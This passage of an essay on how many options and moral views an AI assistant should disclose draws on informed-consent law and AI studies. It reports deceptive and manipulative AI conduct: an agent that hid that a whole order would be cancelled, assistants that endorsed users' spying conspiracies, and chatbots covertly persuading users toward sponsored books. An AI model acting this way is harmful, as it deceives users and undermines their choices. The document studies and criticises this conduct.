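In one example, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. One agent explained that it could cancel only the whole order, and the customer decided to keep the order. Another agent wrote private notes about the request, then asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning that the other items would be cancelled too. The customer agreed.

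The second agent had to use a "think" tool, which lets a model write notes that the customer can't see. Li and colleagues tested this requirement with five models in three settings. The success rate rose in five of the fifteen combinations and fell in the other ten. More private reasoning didn't reliably make messages to the customer longer, and in several settings they got shorter.

To test whether the missing information mattered, the researchers took 214 pairs of runs in which an agent failed at a task after thinking privately but succeeded at the same task without private thinking. In each failed run, they went back to the customer's last decision before the agent first changed anything, such as by cancelling an order. They rewrote the agent's message at that point and let the conversation continue. The table shows how often the agent then got its first change right and how often it succeeded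 at the whole task.

| Added to the agent's message | First change corrected | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| More words, but no missing information | 6.08% | 19.00% |
| Private notes from the failed run | 6.50% | 15.42% |
| Missing information from the successful run | 11.74% | 20.25% |
| Private notes from a successful run with thinking | 16.35% | 25.55% |

Adding the missing information corrected the first change almost twice as often as adding padding. But it barely affected whether the task succeeded, because agents could still make mistakes later. Showing the failed agent's notes worked no better than padding, so simply showing users a model's reasoning wouldn't solve the problem.

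A short instruction to disclose relevant facts before asking for a decision helped more. Among agents that had to think privately, it raised GPT-4o's success rate from 52.3 to 57.6 percent and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 59.2 to 62.6 percent.

The failed agents had most often left out state corrections and constraints, and least often left out options. This suggests that an assistant can list every choice and still mislead someone about which are possible. Missing options could still be a common problem elsewhere, since someone asking how to treat back pain has many more choices than a customer returning a hose.

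The customers were also simulated by another model, GPT-4.1. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulations also failed to predict which scenarios people would find hard. Real customers might miss a constraint even when an agent discloses it.

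### How alike are the answers?

People can make up for a narrow answer by asking again or trying another assistant, but only if the next answer is different. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked models 100 open-ended questions taken from real use, 50 times each, and scored the similarity of the answers on a scale where 1 means practically identical. A model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company gave the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth.

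Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. The original paper compared its scores with those for pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas about the same question. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But nobody has collected a reliable set of human answers to the same questions, and those might resemble one another too.

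When the critics asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers still compared it to a river. Most answers gave a single metaphor, but 132 of the 750 offered several to choose from. Of the 37 comparisons in the data, 26 appeared only in those lists. Asking once for several answers may therefore reveal more than asking the same question again.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) supports this with simple questions that have many valid answers. A single answer from GPT-4o covered 6 percent of the possibilities, a list of up to ten covered 48 percent, and one of up to twenty covered 67 percent. Verbalized sampling, which asks the model to give a probability for each answer, did no better than asking for all the answers.

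Other kinds of prompting have weaker effects. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the model to be original or to play a poet. The strongest of these prompts reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but didn't clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. *DIVERGE* (2026) found that simply adding such prompts to a system that looks up sources gave poor results.

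Training partly causes this narrowness. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training on people's preferences can concentrate a model's answers on a small set of favorites. The survey also describes remedies, such as giving more weight to rare good answers. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a model's layers to their state before this training. The restored models gave a wider range of correct answers while staying accurate, and combining this method with verbalized sampling helped more than using either alone.

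However, similarity between answers is a poor measure of an answer's range. If a question has four reasonable options, an assistant that names all four every time will score as highly repetitive, but it will serve users better than one that names a different option each time. Similarity matters more when someone wants a second opinion, and there Wu and colleagues' findings are somewhat encouraging. When one model reviewed another's medical advice, combinations of models from different companies did better than a company's model reviewing its own work. Different systems therefore seem to miss different things at least some of the time.

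### Handing over judgment

Some users don't want to choose at all. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models classify the conversations, looking for three risks:

- The user might come away with false beliefs.
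- The user might let the assistant make moral judgments for them.
- The user might hand over decisions or actions that depend on their own values.

Severe cases of each kind occurred in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

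In some conversations, users asked 50 or 100 times what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send the assistant's words unchanged. In others, the assistant called someone it knew only from the user's account "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. A few users came back regretting a message they had sent, saying "it wasn't me". Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in only 0.018 percent of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

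These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to others isn't bad in itself, and a single transcript seldom reveals what a person values. The study also can't show that offering more views prevents the problem, because an assistant that "offers multiple perspectives" is already part of its definition of a conversation with no risk to value judgments.

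Users gave conversations with moderate or severe risk more positive ratings than average. A developer that relies on ratings could therefore train an assistant to take over decisions that users would be better off making themselves. In tests, a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier ones.

### Which failures would a wider range cure?

Two participants in the Oxford trial worked from the same scenario, a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is a dangerous bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told the second to seek emergency care and the first to lie down in a dark room.

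A wider range would have helped the first person. The answer could have named the hemorrhage as a possibility and said that a sudden onset makes it more likely. That possibility was reason enough to go to the hospital, even if the user didn't know which explanation was right. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* describes a related weakness in AI models, found in a study co-written by Marc Succi of Mass General Brigham. The models tended to settle on a conclusion too early when they had limited information, but did well when given more complete information.

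Listing more possibilities is less useful when the user has said very little. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user supplied more later. One user with the symptoms of gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. An answer covering every cause of such pain would be very long, but two or three questions would shorten it. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (American Academy of Family Physicians, 2026) concludes that chatbots must get better at asking for information patients don't know is relevant.

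Early experience is encouraging. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervising physicians corrected or supplemented at most six of the conversations and never had to stop one for safety reasons. But the study had no comparison group.

More options can hurt if people can't tell good ones from bad. If an answer lists two conditions and one is correct, someone who picks at random has a 50 percent chance of being right. Adding two incorrect conditions lowers that chance to 25 percent. About a third of the suggestions in the Oxford trial were correct, so for a person choosing at random, another suggestion would help only if its chance of being correct was better than one in three. The conditions a model leaves out are usually less likely than that. Users in the trial needed help telling the suggestions apart, such as a line about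 which symptoms point to each.

Offering more options also doesn't correct a false belief. In some of the worst conversations that Sharma and colleagues found, the assistant agreed that relatives or government agencies were spying on the user and treated technical glitches as proof. An answer should give the ordinary explanations for a glitch, but listing them beside a conspiracy as equal possibilities still makes the conspiracy look plausible. The user needs to hear that a glitch is not evidence of spying, just as the customer with the hose needed to hear that the whole order would go.

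Offering three draft messages would also do little for someone who sends their partner whatever the assistant writes, because they could accept the first draft as easily as they accepted a single one. It would help more if the assistant asked what they want their partner to know and wrote the message from their answer.

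## How many views should an answer give on a contested moral question?

Consent law developed around choices between treatments. A clinical trial can show that one treatment works better than another, but it can't settle whether abortion is wrong. Doctors do face moral disagreement at work, however, and their professional bodies have rules about what to tell a patient when the doctor considers a lawful treatment immoral.

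### When the doctor objects

The American Medical Association gives doctors considerable freedom to decline to provide treatments that violate their deeply held beliefs. But under its *Physician exercise of conscience*, they should still tell the patient about all relevant options, "including options to which the physician morally objects". They should normally also refer the patient to someone who will provide the treatment. A doctor who can't in good conscience make a referral should give the patient impartial guidance on how to find out about the treatment.

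The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, asks for slightly less. Under its guidance *Personal beliefs and medical practice*, an objecting doctor must tell the patient that she doesn't provide the treatment and that he has a right to discuss it with a doctor who doesn't share her objection. She must also make sure he knows enough to arrange this. So she has to name the option but can leave the details to a colleague, who in effect takes the second step of a two-step disclosure.

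The GMC's *Revised Personal beliefs and medical practice guidance draft for consultation* (2026) would go further when the patient has no reasonable alternative. It would require the doctor to discuss all the options and provide the treatment, unless the doctor had a legal right to refuse, as UK doctors do for abortion and IVF. The GMC plans to publish the final version early in 2027.

Catholic Medical Quarterly (2026) objects that the draft "effectively deletes conscientious objection", because employers will tell objecting staff that nobody else can do the job. In *ODOC notes for GMC consultation* (2026), Our Duty of Care similarly worries that contracts for ordinary hospital and general practice jobs could come to include assisted suicide if it became legal. The British Medical Association makes the milder complaint that the draft is ambiguous about when doctors may not follow their beliefs,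 according to Pulse's *BMA calls for greater clarity for GPs in GMC ‘personal beliefs’ guidance*.

These critics mainly object to having to provide a treatment, but a doctor could also object to mentioning it. If she believes a procedure kills an innocent person, telling a patient about it may seem to her like helping it happen. The reply is that a patient can't ask another doctor for something he has never heard of, so by staying silent she would decide a moral question that the law leaves to him. Patient Care's *Conscience aside, most doctors would reveal legal medical options to patients* reports a survey by Farr Curlin and colleagues in which 86 percent of American doctors said they were obliged to present all possible options, and two-thirds thought it acceptable to also explain their moral objection to the patient.

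This rule carries over easily to AI assistants when the options are lawful courses of action. If a pregnant user asks an assistant what she can do, the developer's disapproval of abortion is no reason to leave it out.

The rule is less helpful for moral views. It requires a doctor to tell a patient that abortion is an option, but not to set out the arguments about whether it is wrong. The GMC's current guidance mostly keeps that discussion out of the consultation, since it allows doctors to talk about their own beliefs only if the patient asks directly or would welcome it. Someone who asks an assistant whether abortion is wrong has asked directly and wants to discuss those arguments.

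### Are there moral experts?

The professional practice standard depends on there being a relevant profession. For moral questions, the obvious candidates are moral philosophers, but philosophers disagree about whether moral philosophers are experts on such questions.

C. D. Broad held that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. Peter Singer replied in *Moral Experts* (1972) that they have other advantages. They are trained to spot bad arguments, they know the moral theories and concepts, and they have time to collect the facts and think. Singer argued that people with these advantages should reach sound conclusions more often than people without them.

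David Archard argues in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011) that philosophers can't claim a better command of common-sense morality than everybody else, because they build their theories on it and test them against it. Sarah McGrath's objection is that nobody can check a moral expert's record. We can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we have no independent list of correct moral answers.

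There is also some evidence that training doesn't make moral judgments more stable. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

A panel of ethicists would also differ from the public in what it believes. In Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust's (2014) survey of American professors, 60 percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals morally bad, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. We can't tell from the survey whether the ethicists had thought harder about it or whether people who worry about such things become ethicists.

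Singer's advantages do support a more modest role. Philosophers know which positions people have defended, the best argument for each, and which arguments rest on a confusion. Theologians know the same about their own traditions. This resembles the role of medical experts under *Canterbury*, who identify risks but don't decide which ones matter. Professional opinion would permit too little disclosure if it were the whole standard. Respectable philosophers defend opposite answers to most contested questions, so under *Bolam* an assistant could give any one of those answers and mention no others.

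### Reasonable disagreement

Applying the reasonable-patient standard to moral questions requires distinguishing views a reasonable person might hold from mere mistakes. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls gave the best-known account of why thoughtful people who argue in good faith still disagree. He attributed their disagreement to what he called the burdens of judgment. The evidence is often complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter can weigh them differently. Moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and people's whole experience of life affects how they apply them.

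All of these apply to eating meat. Scientists are unsure what fish feel, people weigh an animal's suffering against human pleasure and custom in different ways, and a farmer and a city vegetarian have seen very different things. Their disagreement doesn't show that either is careless or dishonest.

Rawls's account of reasonable disagreement can serve as a test for which views to include, although he was asking when a state may use its power over citizens who disagree and didn't say what an adviser should tell anyone. A view belongs in the answer if careful, informed people could reach it because of what Rawls called the burdens of judgment, and if a reasonable person deciding what to think would give it weight.

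### Overton pluralism

Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed a similar idea for AI in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Under what they called "Overton pluralism", an answer to a contested question should present the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable at a given time. They distinguished this aim from building a steerable model, which can answer from a particular perspective on request, and a distributional model, which gives each answer as often as people in some population do.

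Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much of the range of opinion models' answers cover. They asked 1,208 American adults to write short opinions on contested questions, vote on one another's opinions, and rate how well answers from eight models represented their own view. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike. An answer covered a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5, and the answer's score was the share of groups it covered.

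On one question, whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions, 60 people fell into three groups. A group of 49 wanted strict rules, a group of 8 wanted companies left alone, and a group of 3 wanted rules balanced against economic costs. OpenAI's o4-mini covered only the view of the largest group and scored 1/3, or 0.33. Llama 4 Maverick covered only the view of the smallest and got the same score. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore calculated a second score that weights each group by its size, which gave o4-mini 49/60, or 0.82, and Llama 3/60, or 0.05.

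Across all 60 questions, the models' unweighted scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Combining the best of the eight answers for each group would have raised the score only to 0.69. A hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group would have had a higher weighted score than every model except DeepSeek V3.

For newer models, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predict the human ratings on the 15 political questions:

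| Model | Score on political questions | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.36 | Human |
| Grok 4 | 0.35 | Predicted |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.33 | Predicted |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.23 | Human |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.22 | Human |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.19 | Predicted |

The predictions were off by as much as 0.10 for one of the earlier models, so the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 is too small to show which did better. All these models are at least a year old. The ranking also depends on the topic, since DeepSeek V3 did best on the 45 questions about family, work, religion and other everyday values.

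These scores show that many people don't find their view in the answers, but 1.0 may be a poor target. The political questions produced 9.6 groups on average, and people approved of 49 percent of the statements written by members of other groups, so many of the groups shared a good deal. An answer with a paragraph for each group would be long and repetitive, and someone whose view got one sentence out of ten might still not feel represented.

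Models may also be bad at counting views. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on arguments from debate sites and found that the models overestimated the number of distinct viewpoints. An assistant told to give every view might split one position into three.

An answer can also cover the topics in a debate without covering the views on them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and by models. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a series of different imaginary readers, its reviews touched on 98 percent of the topics that human reviewers raised. But all the models covered considerably fewer of the human reviewers' perspectives. An answer on gun control could mention crime, hunting and the Constitution and still present only one opinion about them.

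Training appears to have helped models cover more in a single answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that a trained model's answers look more alike partly because each is longer and combines information that was spread over several answers before training. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even fairly small models can learn to present several views in one answer.

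The range of reasonable views also depends on whom one asks. An American sample will produce several positions on gun ownership that few people in Japan hold. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works in this area and found four that met their criteria for studying Overton pluralism. None of the four examined the range of views within a particular country or social group as a separate target. For now, a developer that relies on the benchmark would give users everywhere an American range of views.

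### Balance between two sides

The developers' own tests are narrower. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults: stating political opinions as the assistant's own, covering only one side, intensifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported about 30 percent less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones.

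Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests. One request in a pair might be for an argument supporting the Democratic position on health care, and the other for an argument supporting the Republican one. A model then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether either was a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated both sides evenly in 94 percent of pairs but acknowledged opposing views in only 28 percent.

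That low figure may not be a fault, since a person who asks for a one-sided essay may want one. But it shows that an assistant can be balanced without offering a range of views. An assistant that writes equally good essays for both parties still shows each user only one of them. Two-sided tests also provide little evidence about how an assistant handles the view that both parties are wrong, or questions such as eating meat that don't divide neatly by party.

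Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their political scores with an earlier study in which people judged how slanted the same models seemed. Models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. With only seven models, this is weak evidence that covering more views conflicts with seeming neutral. Such a conflict is plausible, though, because a vague answer from the political center offends few people even if it may not represent what many of them think.

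### When the assistant knows what the user thinks

When an assistant applies the subjective standard to moral views, it can easily confuse what a person would consider significant with what that person already believes.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the claims people made in real online discussions. The models covered fewer of those claims once the user had revealed a belief. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes how, across a population, this could mean an assistant gives conservative answers to conservatives and liberal answers to liberals. Its answers would be diverse overall, but each user would hear only their own opinion.

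A person who wants to know whether his opinion is right needs to hear the case against it. His stated beliefs are a reason to explain that case in terms he would take seriously, not a reason to omit it. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a good test for flattery, in which researchers described the same quarrel to a model from each person's side. A model that told both narrators they had done nothing wrong was being sycophantic.

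Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tried to judge a model's influence on people's opinions without deciding which opinions are right. They used the deliberative poll as their standard. In such a poll, randomly chosen citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then give their opinions again. For the study, 4,088 American adults each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policy, and a control group discussed travel.

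The researchers compared changes of opinion on 65 proposals with those in four earlier deliberative polls. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. The control group showed no such pattern. This is encouraging because it suggests the models mostly moved people in the direction that informed discussion would have.

But the polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by an average of 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the conversations with models did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible reason, though they didn't test it. In a deliberative poll, people hear opposing views from people who hold them, whereas the models had been asked only to be discussion partners. Nobody varied how many views the models presented, so we can't tell whether a wider range would have brought the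 two parties closer.

The yardstick doesn't avoid the question of range either. As Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, experts had to decide what went into the briefing material.

### Popular but ill-founded views

An answer creates false balance when it presents a badly supported view as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer allows this. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The second criterion would include the claim that vaccines cause autism if enough people believed it.

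Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing questions that facts alone can't settle. But their list includes "Are there aliens?" and a request for a conspiracy theory that is likely to be true, and their method identifies views by grouping votes, regardless of what the views are based on. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model can produce many different answers, none of which is a position people support. A range of views therefore needs to be checked for quality as well as counted.

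The filter-then-disclose rule from *McCulloch* can limit how many views an answer gives, if the assistant separates the factual part of a view from the moral part. Suppose someone asks whether the state should require children to be vaccinated. One opponent argues that vaccines cause autism. Another argues that parents should make medical decisions for their children, even at some cost to public health. Epidemiologists can reject the first argument because its factual claim is false, but they have no authority to reject the second, which depends on how much weight parents' rights deserve.

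An answer should leave the autism claim off its list of reasonable positions but still address it. Many users will have heard the claim and some will be relying on it, so it is material. The answer should say that the claim is false and briefly explain how researchers know.

Filtering on moral grounds is harder to justify. Rawls excluded some views because, for him, reasonable people are willing to cooperate with others as equals. By that test, an answer about voting rights needn't include the view that one race should have fewer of them. But a moral filter can also favor one side of a dispute. Rawls was concerned with fairness among citizens, so his test allows the view that animals don't matter morally, which a defender of animals might find just as unreasonable.

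No profession can settle that disagreement, so the developer has to decide which moral views to exclude, and it will be tempted to exclude the ones its staff dislike. It should keep the list of excluded views short and publish it. An unpopular view with a serious argument behind it should stay in, since the case against slavery was once unpopular too.

Leaving out every judgment is not a safe alternative. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* points out that when a user announces a plan to hurt someone, an answer that takes no position may sound like approval. Reasonable people agree about most such plans, so Overton pluralism doesn't call for a list of views on them.

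### Is it wrong to eat meat?

Suppose a student asks an assistant this question, and the assistant remembers that her parents raise sheep. The table shows which views each standard would include, assuming the professional standard means listing every position that moral philosophers take seriously.

| View | Professional | Reasonable person | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using animals for food is wrong, including for milk and eggs | Yes | Yes | Yes, though she may dislike it |
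| Killing animals for food is wrong, but milk and eggs can be acceptable | Yes | Yes, perhaps combined with the first | Yes |
| Factory farming is wrong, but meat from well-kept animals is acceptable | Yes | Yes | Yes, in most detail |
| Eating meat is acceptable, because animals matter much less than people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religious law decides which animals people may eat | Only if theologians count as experts | Yes, in a sentence | Only if she has a religious concern |
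| Eating meat is acceptable because people can't be healthy without it | No | No, but correct the claim | No, but correct the claim |

Good survey data support the professional column. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 48 percent thought it acceptable to eat meat in ordinary circumstances. About 26 percent accepted animal products such as milk but not meat, and 18 percent accepted neither. All three positions are common enough among philosophers that an assistant could not call any of them eccentric.

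The reasonable-person column adds religious law because it matters to a sizable group of those who ask. It can also combine the first two views, because both rest mainly on the argument that people shouldn't kill animals for food they don't need. The last view is factually wrong because well-planned vegetarian diets can keep most adults healthy. A person who believes otherwise would want to know that before deciding.

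The subjective column depends on how the assistant interprets her parents' farm. She has asked whether something her family does for a living is wrong, so the views that condemn it are probably the ones she most needs to hear about, even though a comfortable answer about happy sheep would be easier to give. The farm is a reason to say more about how sheep live and die, and to explain why some people object even when the animals are well kept.

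A good answer to her would therefore give about four views, each with its main reason, and correct the claim about health if it comes up. Four is far fewer than the nine or ten groups for a typical political question in the benchmark, because views that differ only slightly can share a sentence. To check that nothing important has been lost, a developer could use the most useful part of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' method and show the answer to vegans, vegetarians, sheep farmers and observant Muslims. If the vegans say that the sentence about them misstates their view, the answer hasn't disclosed that view, even though it mentions it.

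## When may an assistant offer fewer options, or only one?

Consent law allows a doctor to disclose less in an emergency, when the patient already knows the information, when the patient asks not to hear more, or when the information itself would do serious harm. An assistant can rely on one of these exceptions only where the reason for it also applies.

### Emergencies

In *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit let doctors treat without disclosure when the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to consent, and the harm from not treating is imminent and outweighs any harm the treatment might cause. The doctor should still seek a relative's consent if there is time.

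People who type questions are conscious, so the exception as the court worded it would rarely cover an assistant. But a conscious person can also be too short of time to discuss options. Suppose a user has a headache, her carbon monoxide alarm is sounding, and she asks what might be wrong with her boiler. The assistant should tell her only to get everyone outside and call the emergency services. Possible explanations, such as a blocked flue or a faulty alarm, can wait until she is outside.

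A single instruction works here because it is right whichever explanation is true, and it causes little trouble if the alarm is faulty. For chest pain, "take an aspirin" would be a riskier single instruction than "call an ambulance", since aspirin can harm people who are allergic to it or bleeding.

Under the American Medical Association's ethics code, doctors who withheld information in an emergency should provide it afterwards. An assistant that left out options in an emergency can provide them in its next message. It should also be slow to treat a situation as an emergency. For example, a shopper whose discount ends at midnight still has plenty of time to read about three laptops.

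### What the person already knows

*Canterbury* let doctors leave out dangers that were already known. Hall mentions a similar argument about alternatives, that a doctor needn't raise the option of doing less, or nothing, unless the patient asks, because it is usually fairly obvious. That argument fits poorly with Hall's own report that courts mostly enforce the duty to disclose alternatives when the doctor left out something less invasive. A patient who has just been told about surgery may not think of an option that seems obvious to the doctor.

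An assistant can often tell what a user already knows. The illustrator with the unpaid invoice had already sent three reminders, so the assistant didn't need to suggest a fourth. But people can know about an option without considering it. Someone who asks which of two job offers to accept knows that she could stay in her present job, but she may have stopped thinking about it. Mentioning it takes half a line. An assistant should therefore use this exception mainly to shorten explanations, and drop an option only if the user has tried it or ruled it out.

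### When the person asks not to be told

Patients can waive disclosure. In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), the California Supreme Court said that a doctor need not describe the risks to a patient who asks not to hear them. The law professor Alan Meisel argued in *The "Exceptions" to the Informed Consent Doctrine* (1979) that a waiver counts only if the patient knows that he is entitled to decide and that the doctor has a duty to inform him, and only if nobody pressured him into the waiver.

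"Just tell me what to do" doesn't clearly pass this test. The user may want a recommendation along with the other options, or only the recommendation. If it is her first message, she may not know there is a choice. The assistant can satisfy both readings by recommending one option and naming the others in a single sentence. Oregon's statute similarly requires the doctor to mention alternatives before asking whether the patient wants details. If the user says "just tell me" after seeing the options, she knows what she is declining and is asking for only one.

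The test can be looser when little is at stake. If someone asks for one restaurant for tonight, the assistant can name just one. But if someone asks whether to sell her house, the assistant should mention that she could also rent it out, even if she sounds impatient.

A waiver also applies only to the question the user gave it for. If a user wants just one answer about dinner, an assistant with a memory shouldn't store "prefers one answer" and apply it to a conversation about chemotherapy. When a user asks for the fiftieth time what to say to a partner, as some in Sharma and colleagues' study did, the request might count as a waiver, but the assistant could reasonably ask whether the user still wants it to choose the words.

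### When the information itself would do harm

The therapeutic privilege lets a doctor withhold information that would harm the patient. The D.C. Circuit accepted it where disclosure would make the patient too ill or distraught to decide rationally, cause psychological harm, or hinder the treatment. The court kept the privilege narrow because otherwise it "might devour the disclosure rule itself". A doctor may not stay silent just because the patient might refuse a treatment that the doctor thinks is necessary.

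This limit ruled out one of the reasons Canterbury's surgeon gave for his silence. His other reason, that fear might spoil the result of the operation, could have justified it. But a doctor who claims the privilege has to produce evidence for it, and nothing suggested that Canterbury was unusually fragile. The court also saw no reason why the surgeon couldn't have told Canterbury's mother.

The privilege has not expanded since. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court warned doctors not to use it to prevent a choice they consider bad for the patient. Under the American Medical Association's stricter code, withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent is unethical, except in emergencies where the patient can't decide.

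An assistant has a weaker claim than a doctor to the therapeutic privilege to withhold information. It has not met the user, it usually has no relative to tell instead, and nobody checks its judgment afterwards. A user may seem anxious about a headache because nobody has explained it to her. Telling her that only a tiny share of headaches come from a tumor, and which signs would call for a scan, is more useful than silence. The clearest case for withholding information is a user in a suicidal crisis who asks about methods. Distress may prevent a rational decision, and the information could lead directly to a death. The assistant should withhold it, say so, and help the person reach someone who can help.

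Warnings can also cause the symptoms they describe, which doctors call the nocebo effect. In *Finasteride 5 mg and sexual side effects* (2007), Mondaini and colleagues gave a prostate drug to just over 100 men and told only some of them that it might cause sexual problems. Of the men who were warned, 43.6 percent reported such problems, compared with 15.3 percent of the others. Some of the gap may come from reporting, since warned men may be more willing to mention a problem. Hall says the American Law Institute's Restatement gives doctors some leeway to limit nocebo harm, for example through reassurance.

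This is a reason to be careful with lists of mild side effects, but it has little relevance to whether an assistant should name a treatment. An assistant could name the drug, describe its serious risks, and ask whether the user wants to hear about milder effects, since expecting them can cause them. If the user says no, the assistant is relying on a waiver and doesn't need the privilege.

### Recommending one option

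Recommending one option is different from leaving out the others. Hall notes that the law doesn't forbid doctors from giving their personal opinions, and under *McCulloch*, a doctor is expected to recommend one treatment while describing the other reasonable ones.

Naming the other options gives the patient something to compare the recommendation with. According to LSU Law's *Alternative Treatments*, the professional standard left patients to choose between the doctor's treatment and none, so refusing it could mean losing the doctor. A patient who hears about alternatives can turn down the treatment and keep the doctor. A user has no such relationship to lose, but hearing only one option limits her in a similar way. If an assistant tells her only to take her landlord to court, she can follow the advice or ignore it. If it adds that mediation is cheaper and might preserve the tenancy, she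 can reply that she wants to stay in the apartment, and the assistant may change its recommendation.

A recommendation can steer people too strongly even when every option is on the screen. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book using either a search page or one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Afterwards, they scored how accurately people identified those books, giving zero to anyone who had noticed no bias.

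| Interface | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

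Putting a book first had little effect when the descriptions were neutral. The persuading chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they often described the others flatly or added caveats to them. Conversations with more of this underselling were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. Extravagant praise showed no such link, but the study could hardly have detected one because nearly every sponsored book received such praise. Any links between tactics and choices are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics.

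The stakes in choosing a novel are also low. People in the persuasion groups kept their book instead of a dollar about as often as everyone else, so many of them may have been equally happy with either book. A patient steered away from surgery could lose much more. The experiment still shows that naming the alternatives isn't enough if the assistant makes them sound dull. A recommendation leaves room for disagreement if readers could say afterwards when another option would be better, which a developer can check by asking test readers.

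### When one option makes money

None of the exceptions lets a doctor hide an alternative because another treatment pays better. The leading case on doctors' financial interests is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). John Moore had leukemia, and his doctor at UCLA recommended removing his spleen. Moore alleged that, without telling him, the doctor had already arranged to use the spleen for research and later profited from a patented line of cells grown from it. The California Supreme Court held that Moore could sue over the nondisclosure, even though the operation had a medical purpose. It reasoned that a reasonable patient would want to know about an interest that might affect the doctor's judgment.

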